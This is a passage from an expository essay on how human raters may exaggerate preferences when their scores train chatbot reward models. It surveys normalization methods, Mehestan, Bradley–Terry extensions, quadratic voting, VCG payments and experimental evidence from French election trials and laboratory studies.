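Suppose replies are numbered 1 to 100 and each reply's true value equals its number. Each group of raters scores replies 1 and 2 and a different third reply, so that every reply from 3 to 100 is scored by one group. After range normalization, the group with reply 3 submits scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the group with reply 100 submits 0, about 0.01 and 1. Every reply from 3 to 100 therefore gets a score of 1. Adding more raters to each group doesn't separate these replies, because raters in the same group all submit the same normalized scores.

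Allouah and colleagues use this arrangement to prove that the failure extends beyond range normalization. They show that any method that normalizes each rater's scores independently, then combines the scores for each reply separately, can't always recover preferences that everyone shares. This holds under mild conditions that both the mean and the median meet. As the numbers of replies and raters grow, the correlation between the results and the true values falls to zero. Dividing each rater's scores by their standard deviation fails in the same way.

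Their own algorithm, Mehestan, instead compares raters through the options they have in common:

1. It applies range normalization to each rater's scores.
2. For each pair of raters who both distinguish between the same two options, it compares the gaps they leave between them, and it uses these ratios to stretch or shrink each rater's scale.
3. It shifts each rater's scores up or down so that they line up with other people's scores for the same options.
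4. It combines the adjusted scores for each option with the regularized median.

Both groups in the example scored replies 1 and 2. The gap between those replies is 0.5 on the first group's scale and about 0.01 on the second group's, so the second scale needs stretching by a factor of 49.5. Reply 100 is then 49.5 times as far above reply 1 as reply 3 is, which matches the true values.

Comparing raters this way creates a new opening for manipulation. A dishonest rater can submit scores that shrink an opponent's scale until the opponent seems almost indifferent. Mehestan therefore uses the Lipschitz-robustified mean for the second and third steps, and Allouah and colleagues prove that the whole procedure is L-Lipschitz resilient. They also prove that it recovers unanimous preferences if every two raters have a usable pair of options in common and each option has more than

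(8 / L) × (largest gap / smallest gap)²

raters, where the gaps are differences between true values. For four options worth −2, −1, 1 and 2 and L = 0.1, that means more than 1,280 raters per option. A tighter cap requires more raters, although this formula gives a number that is sufficient, and fewer may do.

Allouah and colleagues ran experiments on simulated data, in which 150 raters scored subsets of 300 options. The honest raters agreed on the true values but used different scales. Half the raters never scored the best fifth of the options, and the other half never scored the worst fifth, so that the missing scores would be unrepresentative. The researchers measured the correlation between each method's results and the true values, averaged over 20 runs.

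When all raters were honest, Mehestan recovered the true values well once people had scored enough options, while range normalization followed by a median did not. When scores were very sparse, range normalization did better, because Mehestan had too few raters to compare. Setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only a little. In the test with dishonest raters, each honest rater scored about 8% of the options, so each option had about 12 honest raters, far fewer than the theorem requires. Mehestan still performed better with L = 0.1 than without a cap.

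The dishonest raters in this test all submitted the same random scores for every option. This models vandalism reasonably well, but a strategic rater would choose which scores to exaggerate. The paper leaves open whether Mehestan is strategyproof.

### Sliders and comparisons

Bounded influence is also possible when raters compare two options on a slider. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, extend the Bradley–Terry model to answers r between −1 and 1, or on any other scale. If d is the difference between two options' scores, the probability of answer r is proportional to

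f(r) × e^(r × d),

where f describes how people answer when the options are equally good. The method also assumes in advance that scores are probably close to zero, with a variance of σ², which again acts like a spring.

Raters can always raise an option's score by overstating the margin in its favour. But if the slider has fixed ends, one comparison can change the scores by at most an amount proportional to σ². With a flat f, a σ² of 1 and a single comparison, an answer of 0.2 puts the preferred option 0.24 ahead, and an answer of 1 puts it 1.24 ahead. If raters can write any number and f is a bell curve with variance 1, an answer of 1,000 puts it 667 ahead. Fageot and colleagues prove that this unlimited version isn't resilient, and that the version with fixed ends isn't either if the spring is removed.

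The limit applies to each comparison, so someone who makes many comparisons can have more influence. Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos to decide which ones it should recommend, handles this in two stages. It first fits a generalized Bradley–Terry model to each contributor's comparisons, which are made on a 21-position slider, and then combines the contributors' scores using the methods of *Robust Sparse Voting*.

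*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to accept ratings as well, treating each one as a comparison with an imaginary option whose score the model learns. As before, each answer has a limited effect if the scale has fixed ends. In simulations with a fixed budget for feedback, collecting both ratings and comparisons was more accurate than collecting either alone when the ranking of the best options mattered most and the extra comparisons focused on those options.

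The original model can't score an option that nobody has compared, but a reward model constantly has to score new replies. Generalizing to new options creates another reason for raters to misreport. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, adapted here to warnings. Suppose a model scores replies by multiplying the number of warnings by a learned weight. A rater says that a reply with one warning is better than a reply with two. The model lowers the weight, so the reply the rater preferred also loses points and may now fall behind a reply with no warnings.

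The paper identifies a class of models that can score new options without this fault, including those that group videos by channel. Many widely used systems, including large language models, lack this guarantee. A rater who sees his honest answer lower the score of the reply he chose has a reason to answer tactically, even if the system ignores how strongly he states his preference.

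## Making strong answers costly to the rater

Under most of the rules so far, a rater pays no more for a strong answer than for a weak one. The proof that a strategyproof rule for two options can't use intensity relied on this. Charging more for stronger answers can make them believable, but whether people answer in proportion to how strongly they feel depends on how fast the price rises.

### Why the price should be a square

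Suppose a company lets raters buy influence over whether its chatbot adds an alcohol warning to every answer about painkillers. One rater would pay up to $200 to keep the warning out, and another would pay up to $600 to have it in. Both think one more unit of influence has a 1% chance of changing the result, so a unit is worth $2 to the first rater and $6 to the second.

If v units cost v² dollars, a little more influence costs 2v dollars per unit, which is the derivative of v². The first bit is almost free, and each further bit costs more than the last. A rater should keep buying until the next bit costs as much as it is worth to him:

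2v = p × u, so v = p × u / 2,

where u is his intensity in dollars and p is the chance that one more unit changes the result. The first rater buys 1 unit for $1, and the second buys 3 units for $9. Their influence is in the same proportion as their intensities. Three raters like the first would exactly balance the second, as they would under the utilitarian sum.

Exaggerating now loses the rater money. If the first rater also bought 3 units, he would pay $9 for influence worth $6 to him. Buying 1 unit gives him a net gain of $1.

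A flat price doesn't work. At $4 a unit, the first rater buys nothing because a unit is worth only $2 to him, while the second keeps buying until he runs out of money or the result is so safe that another unit is worth less than $4 to him. Other rising prices give both raters some influence, but in the wrong proportion.

| Price of v units, in dollars | First rater buys | Second rater buys | Second rater's influence relative to the first's |
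|---|---|---|---|
| 4v | 0 | As much as he can | No limit |
| v to the power 1.5 | 1.78 | 16 | 9 times |
| v² | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| v³ | 0.82 | 1.41 | 1.7 times |

Lalley and Weyl (2014) explain in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that the argument holds only for a quadratic price, because only quadratic functions have derivatives that increase linearly.

### Influence points and voice credits

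Lalley and Weyl credit Theodore Groves and John Ledyard with first suggesting quadratic prices for collective decisions. In *A Mechanism for Selecting Public Goods When Preferences Must Be Elicited*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1980) gave the first argument that the price has to be quadratic. They wanted a procedure that would choose the amounts of several public goods while giving people a reason to report their preferences correctly.

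The mechanism uses influence points instead of money. Each person gets a fixed number of points to spread over the goods, and can raise or lower the amount of each good by the square root of the points they spend on it. The organizer adds up these changes, adjusts the amounts, and repeats the process until the changes add up to zero.

Suppose a rater has 25 points to spend on two chatbot settings, the length of replies and the prominence of warnings. If he spends 9 points on length and 16 on warnings, his pushes are 3 and 4. Spending all 25 on warnings would raise that push only from 4 to 5, and he would lose his whole say over length. (This is the fixed sum-of-squares budget from the discussion of normalization.)

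If a rater likes a result less the further it is from his ideal point, he does best in any single round by pushing straight towards that point. Everyone pushes with the same total force, so the process can only stop at the geometric median, where the pushes cancel. But the geometric median isn't strategyproof, so a rater who can foresee later rounds may gain by pushing in another direction. According to Lalley and Weyl, Hylland and Zeckhauser conjectured but didn't prove that their procedure would reach the best outcome when preferences are private.

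Quadratic voting applies the same price to votes between two options. For democracies, *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) proposes that people buy votes with "voice credits". If they can use the credits only for voting, a strong vote on one decision leaves them fewer credits for other decisions. How a rater spends credits therefore shows which decisions matter most to him, but not whether he cares more than other people do. Two raters with equal credits will buy the same votes even if one cares ten times as much about every decision.

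How much raters pay can reveal that difference, but it also reflects their wealth. If a dollar matters half as much to a rich rater as to a poor one, the rich rater will buy twice as much influence even when they care equally about the warning.

### Tie chances, extra accounts and vote trading

The formula v = p × u / 2 makes influence proportional to intensity only if p is the same for everyone. A rater who thinks an extra unit has a 2% chance of changing the result will buy twice as many units as an equally concerned rater who thinks the chance is 1%.

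Lalley and Weyl show that the chance of changing the result differs even among perfectly rational voters. In their model, each voter knows his own intensity and the distribution from which everyone else's is drawn. Most voters face nearly the same chance, so they buy votes nearly in proportion to their intensities. But if one side has more at stake on average, rare extremists on the other side may each buy enough votes to overturn the result alone.

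The size of the expected majority explains why. If it were small, many opponents would gain by buying enough votes to overturn it, so it couldn't stay small. If it were very large, nobody could change the result, and its supporters would have no reason to pay for votes. The majority settles at a size that only the most extreme opponents would pay to overturn. The probability that a group of N voters includes such an opponent falls in proportion to 1/N. Lalley and Weyl prove that the expected loss of total utility, as a share of the total at stake, shrinks to zero as the group grows. The loss should therefore be small on a platform with a million users, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that for a panel of five annotators.

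Quadratic prices also require each person to have only one account. As *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) explains, someone who splits a budget w equally over n accounts gets

n × √(w/n) = √(n × w)

votes, which is √n times as many as he would get from one account. With $9, he can buy 3 votes from one account, 9 from nine accounts, or 90 from 900. On a service where anyone can open accounts freely, strong answers become cheap again.

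*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that two people can get a similar advantage without extra accounts by colluding. Suppose two raters have 8 credits each and care about different decisions. Alone, each can buy √8, or about 2.8, votes on the decision he cares about. If each agrees to spend half his credits on the other's decision, both decisions get 2 + 2 = 4 votes. However, a 2017 analysis by Weyl, cited in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), found quadratic voting somewhat robust to certain forms of collusion and fraud.

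### Rationing strong answers over many decisions

A designer can also make strong answers scarce by linking decisions instead of using quadratic voting. In 2005, the economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes for committees that meet regularly. Each member gets one vote per decision but may save it for later, and the side with more votes wins.

Suppose four raters face four decisions, and the painkiller replies come last. Three raters slightly prefer reply A and cast one vote each. The fourth, who cares much more, gave up his say in the first three decisions to save his votes, and casts all four for B, which wins. Casella found that people vote more heavily when they care more, and that such storable votes usually improve on majority voting. Her analysis suggests that this improvement holds if there are enough voters, preferences aren't too polarized, or the series of decisions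 is long enough.

Each extra vote a person casts on painkillers here always leaves him one fewer for other decisions, however many he has already cast. So someone who already knows he cares most about the painkiller decision may save all his votes for it, even if he cares about it only a little more than the rest. He has more reason to spread his votes when he doesn't yet know how much the later decisions will matter to him.

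In 2007 Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein published a more general method. They assume the designer knows how often people hold each kind of preference, and require each person's reports to match those frequencies. If annotators feel strongly about half of all comparisons on average, each annotator with 100 comparisons must label exactly 50 "much better" and 50 "slightly better". It then makes sense for annotators to save the strong label for the comparisons that matter most to them.

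Some honest annotators will have to mislabel a few of their answers. Someone who feels strongly about 54 of his 100 comparisons must call four of them slight. If each preference is equally likely to be strong or slight, independently of the others, an annotator has to mislabel about 4% of 100 comparisons on average, but only 0.4% of 10,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that, with enough linked decisions, the results come close to those the designer would choose if he knew everyone's true preferences.

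Annotators already make thousands of comparisons, so a quota on "much better" would be easy to introduce. But the proof requires that preferences be independent across decisions and people, and that the decisions be of the same kind. An annotator who cares only about alcohol warnings doesn't fit these assumptions. He can use all his strong labels on replies about warnings and assign the rest at random. The designer also has to know the right quota. If one annotator really has strong preferences more often than the others, the quota will hide that difference.

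### Charging for the loss to others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which combines work by three economists from 1961 to 1973, makes honesty the best choice even in a single decision. Each rater states in dollars how much he values each option, and the option with the highest total wins. Each rater then pays an amount equal to the loss his participation causes the others.

Suppose three raters choose between A and B:

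| Rater | Prefers | By | Winner without him | What he pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | $30 | B, by 40 to 20 | $20 |
| Second | A | $20 | B, by 40 to 30 | $10 |
| Third | B | $40 | A, by 50 to 0 | $0 |

A wins by $50 to $40. Without the first rater, B would have won and the other two raters would have been $20 better off in total, so the first rater pays $20 for a result worth $30 to him. The third rater doesn't change the result, so he pays nothing.

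The third rater could make B win by claiming it is worth $60 to him. He would then pay the $50 that the other two lose, for a result worth only $40 to him. The first rater gains nothing by claiming more than $30, because A already wins and his payment depends only on the others' numbers. If he claimed less than $20, B would win and he would lose his $10 profit.

After paying, each rater is left with his own value for the result plus the others' stated values, minus an amount he can't influence. He therefore wants the option with the highest total of his own true value and the others' stated values, and answering honestly gets that option chosen. He doesn't need to guess the chance of a tie.

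The VCG payment also helps to explain the quadratic price. Suppose that the others' net preference for B is equally likely to take any value near zero, with probability f of falling in any given one-dollar interval. A rater who states v dollars for A changes the result only if the others favour B by less than v, which has probability f × v. When he does, he pays their margin, which averages v/2. His expected payment is

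f × v × v/2 = f × v² / 2,

which rises with the square of his stated intensity. Tideman and Plassmann (2016) trace quadratic voting back to the VCG family, and argue that all these mechanisms apply the principle that everyone should bear the marginal cost of his actions.

Collusion is a serious weakness of VCG. Suppose the first two raters actually value A at only $5 each, so B should win by $40 to $10. If both claim $100, A wins by $200 to $40. If either dropped out, A would still win by $100 to $40, so neither pays anything. One person with two accounts could do the same.

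*A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods* argues that Clarke's version of the payment gives richer voters disproportionate influence. It proposes grouping a large population by wealth and weighting the votes so that each group has equal influence on average. A company would need to know how wealthy its raters are to do this for a chatbot.

The organizer also has to decide what to do with the $30 he collects in the example. If he shares it out in a way that depends on people's answers, they may again have a reason to lie. For quadratic payments, *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping the money within the group by having each person pay the others the square of the support or opposition he expresses for each option.

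### Payments in the training of language models

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the VCG idea to a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as a firm's departments or a city's hospitals. Each group reports its size and a reward model. Training then maximizes the groups' total expected reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty for departing from the original model.

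The rewards can't be negative, and they are normalized so that either the highest reward or the sum of the rewards is 1. Groups can still gain by exaggerating. If a group prefers some responses to others, and even its worst response has a reward above zero, it always gains by reporting a lower reward for that response, whatever the other groups do. Sun and colleagues also show that groups can usually gain by lying when their lowest reward is already zero.

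For example, suppose two groups of equal size disagree about two responses that the original model gives equally often. The first group's true rewards are 1 and 0.5, the second's are 0.5 and 1, and the weight on the standard penalty is 1. The table shows what happens if the first group reports 0 for the response it likes less.

| First group reports | Chance of its favourite | Its expected reward | VCG payment | Reward minus payment |
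|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 (honest) | 50% | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 1 and 0 | 62% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Without payments, the lie raises the group's reward from 0.75 to 0.81. If the group has to pay, lying costs it more than it gains, because the payment covers the second group's loss and any increase in the penalty for changing the model.

Sun and colleagues prove that, under this payment, a group always does best by reporting both its size and its rewards honestly. If measurement errors shift the reported rewards by at most ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by lying. To calculate the payments exactly, however, the company has to train one additional model per group, to see what model it would have produced without that group. It can save money by comparing checkpoints from the main training run, but then the proof no longer strictly applies. If it cuts the extra runs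 short instead, honesty remains the best choice, but the company may owe money to some groups.

The researchers tested the scheme on seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. In one test, one group wanted harmless replies and the other wanted funny ones. Without payments, groups got models they liked better by overstating their size or exaggerating how far their rewards differed from the other group's. With payments, honesty was best in every case tested. The result without payments is more informative, because the theorem already predicts the result with them. The tests used reward models in place of real groups, so they don't show whether real departments would exaggerate.

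Other methods avoid payments by ignoring intensity. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a reply. They show that a developer can get honest answers by holding a separate vote on each query and counting only which reply each person prefers, though three mild preferences then outvote one strong opposing preference again.

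Advertisers are more natural customers for a payment scheme, since they already pay for influence. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) proposes an auction, MOSAIC, for situations such as two advertisers both wanting a mention when a user asks how to learn an instrument. MOSAIC generates several candidate replies and picks one at random, with odds that favour replies that the advertisers value and that an ordinary chatbot would be likely to give.

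The ordinary VCG payment fails here because it requires the best choice among all possible replies, which nobody can compute. If the auction uses a slightly worse choice, advertisers may gain by lying. Soumalias and colleagues instead calculate payments from the odds that the auction actually uses, so advertisers do best by being honest even when there are only a few candidate replies.

Tests of the auction used 50 queries with 25 random seeds each. With twenty candidate replies, the results came close to the estimated optimum, provided the model writing the replies had descriptions of the advertisers. But advertisers can't always protect themselves by staying out of the auction, because the reply may then favour a competitor. The payments also don't measure how much the user minds the advertising. The user's interests count only through the preference for replies that an ordinary chatbot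 would give.

These schemes require participants to supply numerical rewards, or a model that implies them. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) ask only for comparisons in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*. They study a planner who divides a task among people with private costs, such as a grid operator who asks households to use less heating. Each household answers K questions about which of two plans it prefers. The planner fits a Bradley–Terry model to each household's answers, then uses the fitted costs to calculate the plan and the VCG payments.

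The most a household can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K. In simulations with 1,000 questions per household, the true cost parameters lay between 0.1 and 0.5. A household that overstated its parameters by 0.2 could raise its utility by up to 0.22 under a scheme that simply paid households their estimated costs, but by at most 0.01 under VCG.

Landolt and colleagues infer the intensity of preferences from comparisons by assuming that people choose less reliably when the stakes are small, and that the planner knows exactly how reliability depends on money. These assumptions may be reasonable for similar heating plans, but they are less reasonable for chatbot replies, where raters may reject a spelling mistake as reliably as dangerous medical advice.

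### Raters who don't pay

Paying annotators doesn't by itself rule out VCG. A company could pay each annotator a fixed fee minus his VCG payment. The fee doesn't depend on his answers, so honesty would still be his best choice.

An annotator who will never use the chatbot has no stake in it. His honest value for either reply is $0, and if he states anything else he risks a deduction. The company hired him to judge the replies, but it would get honest reports of indifference. VCG payments therefore suit departments, advertisers and households better than they suit paid annotators.

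Users do have a stake, but they are hard to charge. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes even contracts and performance tests as infeasible with ordinary, anonymous users. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) adds that settling a payment for every query is costly on mobile services.

Instead of charging money, a developer could require effort, for example a written explanation with every "much better". Unlike money, the effort benefits nobody else unless the explanations are useful. *Efficient Voting with Penalties* finds that such penalties are worth imposing only if preference intensities are likely to vary enough between people. Otherwise, the best rule is a majority vote with weights fixed in advance and no penalties.

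In Hao and Duan's scheme, drivers who exaggerate lose future influence. Drivers report how likely it is that a route is congested, and the platform later checks the reports against road sensors and gives less weight to drivers whose reports were inaccurate. For example, if the platform penalized squared error, a driver who thinks congestion is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, but 0.30 for reporting 1. Hao and Duan prove that their own weighting rule makes honest reports optimal for drivers who want long-term influence. The rule requires a correct answer to check reports against, and no sensor can measure how much a rater minds a missing alcohol warning.

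## Whether people overstate in practice

All the remedies for exaggeration have drawbacks. Taking the median discards strong minority feelings, a cap needs many raters for each reply, and payments are hard to collect from chatbot users. The remedies are worth using only if people would otherwise overstate. Defenders of plain ratings tend to think that most people wouldn't, while critics expect people to overstate, as the theory predicts.

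### French voters with a scale

*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports an experiment conducted during the first round of the 2017 French presidential election. Researchers invited voters leaving four polling stations to vote again under other rules. Each participant first approved or didn't approve each of the eleven candidates, then graded them all on a randomly assigned scale. Under the rule being tested, the candidate with the highest total would win. In Hérouville-Saint-Clair, 661 people took part, using scales of 0 to 3 or 0 to 5.

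Strategic voters would have used only the two ends of the scale, at least for candidates who could win, but few of these voters did.

| Share of ballots | Scale 0 to 3 | Scale 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only end grades, all eleven candidates | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Only end grades, five main candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Both the lowest and the highest grade used | 83.5% | 65.0% |

The row for the main candidates is the fairest test, because a strategic voter has no reason to care what grade he gives a candidate who can't win. Even in that row, the figure for the shorter scale is probably higher than the true share of strategic voters. Someone who wants as much influence as possible would use only end grades on either scale. Because voters were randomly assigned to the scales, the share of such people should be about the same in both columns, and no more than roughly 9%. Many of the others who used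 only end grades on the short scale probably had opinions that rounded to 0 or 3.

The bottom row points to understatement. Nearly everyone gave some candidate a 0, so the 35% who didn't use the full range of the longer scale didn't give even their favourite a 5. A voter whose highest grade is 3 out of 5 has at most three fifths of the influence of one who uses both 0 and 5. Baujard and colleagues object to long scales because such scales give more weight to voters willing to use the extremes. Range normalization would remove this inequality.

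An earlier experiment, during the 2012 election, included a scale from 0 to 20. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, found that about 42% of the grades on this scale were 0, counting blanks, and only 3% were 20. Each ballot listed ten candidates, so at least 70% of ballots gave nobody a 20. About two thirds of all grades were multiples of five. French schools mark out of 20, and many voters seem to have given each candidate the grade they thought the candidate deserved, as a teacher would.

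### How the scale changed the results

The choice of scale also affected candidates' rankings. In 2012, voters in one town used the grades −1, 0 and 1, and voters in another city used 0, 1 and 2. After the researchers weighted both groups to match the national vote, François Hollande came first on both scales. Marine Le Pen, whom many voters strongly rejected, came fifth on the 0-to-2 scale and eighth on the scale that included −1.

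Part of this difference came from how blanks were counted. A blank counted as 0, the worst grade on one scale and the middle grade on the other, so unknown candidates gained from the scale with negative grades even though voters hadn't chosen to help them. In the 2017 experiment, researchers corrected this by counting every blank as the lowest grade and telling voters so.

The labels on the grades still mattered. In Strasbourg, about 250 people used each of the three-grade scales, and adding 1 to every grade on the scale with a −1 makes the averages comparable. The little-known Jacques Cheminade averaged 0.14 without a negative grade and 0.37 with one, because people who didn't support him had no wish to punish him with a −1. Le Pen's change from 0.15 to 0.18 was within the range of chance.

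That doesn't refute the theory, since Cheminade couldn't win and a strategic voter could give him any grade without affecting who won. The theory has more trouble explaining Benoît Hamon, whom Baujard and colleagues count among the main candidates. His average grade rose from 1.09 to 1.28, and it rose significantly on the four-grade scales too. Adding a constant to every grade doesn't change who wins, so voters who cared only about the winner should have treated the two scales as equivalent. In the raw ballots, switching scales even changed the leader from Jean-Luc Mélenchon to Hamon, though the gap between them on the negative scale was small and the sample wasn't representative.

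Voters' other grades also reflected how they felt. On the scale from 0 to 5, only 7% of those who didn't approve of Le Pen gave her an intermediate grade, compared with 45% of those who didn't approve of Emmanuel Macron. Both were serious contenders, so a strategic voter trying to stop either one would usually give that candidate a 0.

But all these ballots were hypothetical, although the 2012 researchers asked participants to treat the exercise like a real vote. *Incentivized Choice in Large-Scale Voting Experiments* points out that people in a hypothetical election can safely ignore the trade-offs that lead real voters to vote tactically. Baujard and colleagues expect that voting would be more strategic if a country adopted the rule, because parties and the media would explain how to use it. The French results are good evidence of how people fill in an unfamiliar scale when nothing depends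 on it, but much weaker evidence of how they would vote under a rule that campaigns have had years to study.

### When money depends on the result

In laboratory experiments, participants can have a stake in the result while the experimenter knows their true preferences. The experimenter tells each participant which result will earn them the most, so any report that differs from that result is a misreport.

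Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, ran an experiment with 120 participants in groups of five. Each group divided 100 units among three public projects. Every participant was assigned an ideal division and earned more the closer the group's result came to it. Half the groups used the mean of the five members' proposals. The other half used the median for each project, rescaled so that the three medians added up to 100.

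One participant's ideal division among three projects was 10, 65 and 25. If everyone in his group proposes their ideal, the mean is 23, 22.6 and 54.4, which gives his favourite project far less than he wants. If he instead proposes spending everything on that project, the mean becomes 21, 29.6 and 49.4, and its total distance from his ideal falls from 84.8 to 70.8.

Participants quickly learned to exaggerate. When they knew only their own ideals, the share of honest proposals under the mean rule fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. Over the whole experiment, about 6% of proposals under that rule were honest. About 36% matched the equilibrium strategy exactly, which usually meant putting everything on one project, and 49% came within a tenth of it. In one arrangement, where the equilibrium strategy required some participants to put everything on a project other than the one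 they cared about most, only 11% of proposals matched it exactly. So participants exaggerated readily when the best lie was obvious, but found it much less often when they had to calculate it.

Proposals were honest more often under the median than under the mean, but still only 19% of the time, although honesty was among the best replies in 18 of the 20 roles if the others were honest too. In the other two roles, the rescaling made it possible to gain by lying, but nobody found how. About 43% of all proposals were lies that would not have left the participant worse off if the others had told the truth. For example, a participant whose ideal is already above the median can name a still higher figure without changing the result. Some participants wrote in a questionnaire that they had tried to irritate the others.

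A low rate of honesty isn't the same as a high rate of strategic exaggeration. Most participants misreported even under the median, when they had nothing to gain, so the mean's incentives can't explain all the misreporting. Proposals were, however, significantly further from participants' true ideals under the mean. Participants also earned about 18% more per round under the median, although the equilibria the researchers had singled out gave the same results under both rules.

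Puppe and Rollmann note that their results agree with two earlier laboratory studies in which groups chose a single number. Marchese and Montefiori (2011) also found strategic reports under the mean, and Block (2014) found that people often misreported under the median when honesty would have left them no worse off.

Difficulty has a similar effect in laboratory elections. In *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules*, Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010) found that rational-choice theory predicted individual votes very well under approval voting and in one-round elections, but poorly in two-round elections, where the best vote is harder to work out. They concluded that people vote strategically when the calculation isn't too demanding, and otherwise use rules of thumb or vote sincerely. The calculation is about as easy as it can be when people rate two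 chatbot replies and their ratings are simply added up.

Paying people may also change how they read a scale. *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting* (Igersheim, Baujard and colleagues, 2016) compared the 2012 election experiment with a laboratory experiment in which payments determined which candidate each participant should prefer. People used the different scales in similar ways in the laboratory but not at the polling stations. The researchers suggest that a grade, especially a negative one, may mean something different when it applies to a real politician. Chatbot replies probably fall between these two cases, since a rater may find a reply offensive or moving but is unlikely to feel sympathy for it.

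### Judges who care who wins

Sports judges are experts who score in public on a familiar scale, and some of them want a particular athlete to win. The economist Eric Zitzewitz found in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006) that judges in ski jumping and figure skating gave athletes from their own countries higher scores than the other judges on the panel did.

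That difference could be sincere, since a judge who grew up with the style his country's skaters are taught may think it better. But Zitzewitz also found that the bias varied with the stakes and with how much scrutiny the event received, which is harder to explain by taste alone. In ski jumping, the other judges compensated for a colleague's national bias, while in figure skating they appeared to trade votes and judge in blocs.

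A ski jumping judge who inflated a score could expect other judges to offset some of the effect, while a figure skating judge could expect help from judges who wanted a favour in return. A developer who sees only the total ratings can't tell whether raters are offsetting each other's exaggeration or adding to it.

### What AI feedback data can reveal

Nobody gave the raters in the best-known AI datasets a comparable reason to exaggerate. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's stated sums by that labeler's standard deviation and plotted the results together. The distribution has a single peak, and its tails fall off faster than the Bradley–Terry model would imply. If the labelers had mostly used one huge positive sum and one huge negative sum, the distribution would have two peaks with little between them.

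A single peak doesn't rule out every strategy, though. The labeler imagined earlier, who saved his influence for 50 of his 5,000 judgments, all about alcohol warnings, would also produce a single peak, with those 50 answers ten standard deviations from zero. They would be easy to miss in a chart of 25,000 answers from five people because they would make up only 0.2% of the total. Thin tails suggest that this wasn't common, but a separate chart for each labeler and each subject would be a better check.

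In any case, the labelers had little reason to exaggerate, since they had no evident stake in the model and probably knew little about how their sums would enter its training. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, has a similar limitation. In it, 1,500 people from 75 countries used a slider to score replies from 21 language models in conversations that included values and controversial subjects. Many participants presumably had strong views, but that doesn't mean they expected their scores to change a chatbot they would go on using.

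Moderate answers from raters like these are compatible with both positions. Defenders of plain ratings can say that people are honest by default. Critics can answer that these raters were honest because lying would have gained them nothing, and that participants in Puppe and Rollmann's Karlsruhe experiment took only five rounds to stop answering honestly.

### Why an extreme answer is hard to interpret

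Two extreme ratings alone are not enough to tell whether a rater is exaggerating. A rater who moves the slider to 100 for one reply and to 0 for another may be exaggerating to influence the result, or he may think that one reply is excellent and the other dangerous. He may also use the ends of any scale, a habit that survey researchers call an extreme response style. Or he may be in a hurry, and the ends of a slider are easy to hit.

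More data of the same kind helps only a little. If the rater gives extreme answers on every subject, response style becomes more likely, but a rater exaggerating strategically to influence everything would do the same. If he gives them only on alcohol warnings, he may be exaggerating strategically or may care about that subject. Comparing him with other raters doesn't settle the question either, because their training or prompts may differ, as with the two firms that labeled Nvidia's data.

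Some hasty or confused answers can be detected because they contradict each other. In the 2012 election experiment, Baujard and colleagues checked whether each voter's grades contradicted his approvals, for instance whether he gave a higher grade to a candidate he hadn't approved than to one he had. This happened on 3.8% of ballots with the scale from 0 to 2 and on 8.9% with the scale from 0 to 20. The check doesn't detect careful exaggerators, because they keep their options in the right order.

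Correcting for the wrong cause of extreme ratings can do harm. If a developer shrinks them all because he suspects strategy, he also shrinks honest warnings, such as one from a rater who has seen an accident. Treating them all as strong feelings rewards raters who have learned to choose the ends of the slider regardless of how strongly they feel.

### A test that would separate the causes

A better test would change only the incentive to exaggerate. The same people would give ratings to be combined by mean and by median, each once when the result affects them and once when it doesn't. Response style should be the same in all four conditions. Strategic exaggeration should appear mainly when the ratings are combined by mean and the result affects the rater, because a rater with one ideal figure can't gain by exaggerating under a median.

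In a hypothetical example, a group uses a slider from 0 to 10 to decide how prominent a chatbot's safety warnings should be. One rater's ideal is 6, but he tends to choose high numbers on any slider. The answers below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| | Result is the mean | Result is the median |
|---|---|---|
| The result affects nobody | 7 | 7 |
| He will use the resulting chatbot | 10 | 7.5 |

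His habit adds 1 to every answer. Knowing that he will use the chatbot raises his answer by 0.5 even under the median, perhaps because he now takes the question more seriously. Under the mean, the same knowledge raises it by 3. The difference between the two increases,

(10 − 7) − (7.5 − 7) = 2.5,

is the estimate of strategic exaggeration. It may be too low, because he has reached the top of the slider and might have gone further. The experimenter doesn't need to know that his ideal is 6, which is useful outside the laboratory, where nobody can assign people their opinions. With one rater, a careless answer could produce the same pattern, so the test needs enough people for such errors to average out.

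The group should set a single quantity rather than choose between replies. When raters care about which reply wins, they can sometimes gain by misreporting even under a median, so the median no longer gives the comparison a baseline of honest reports.

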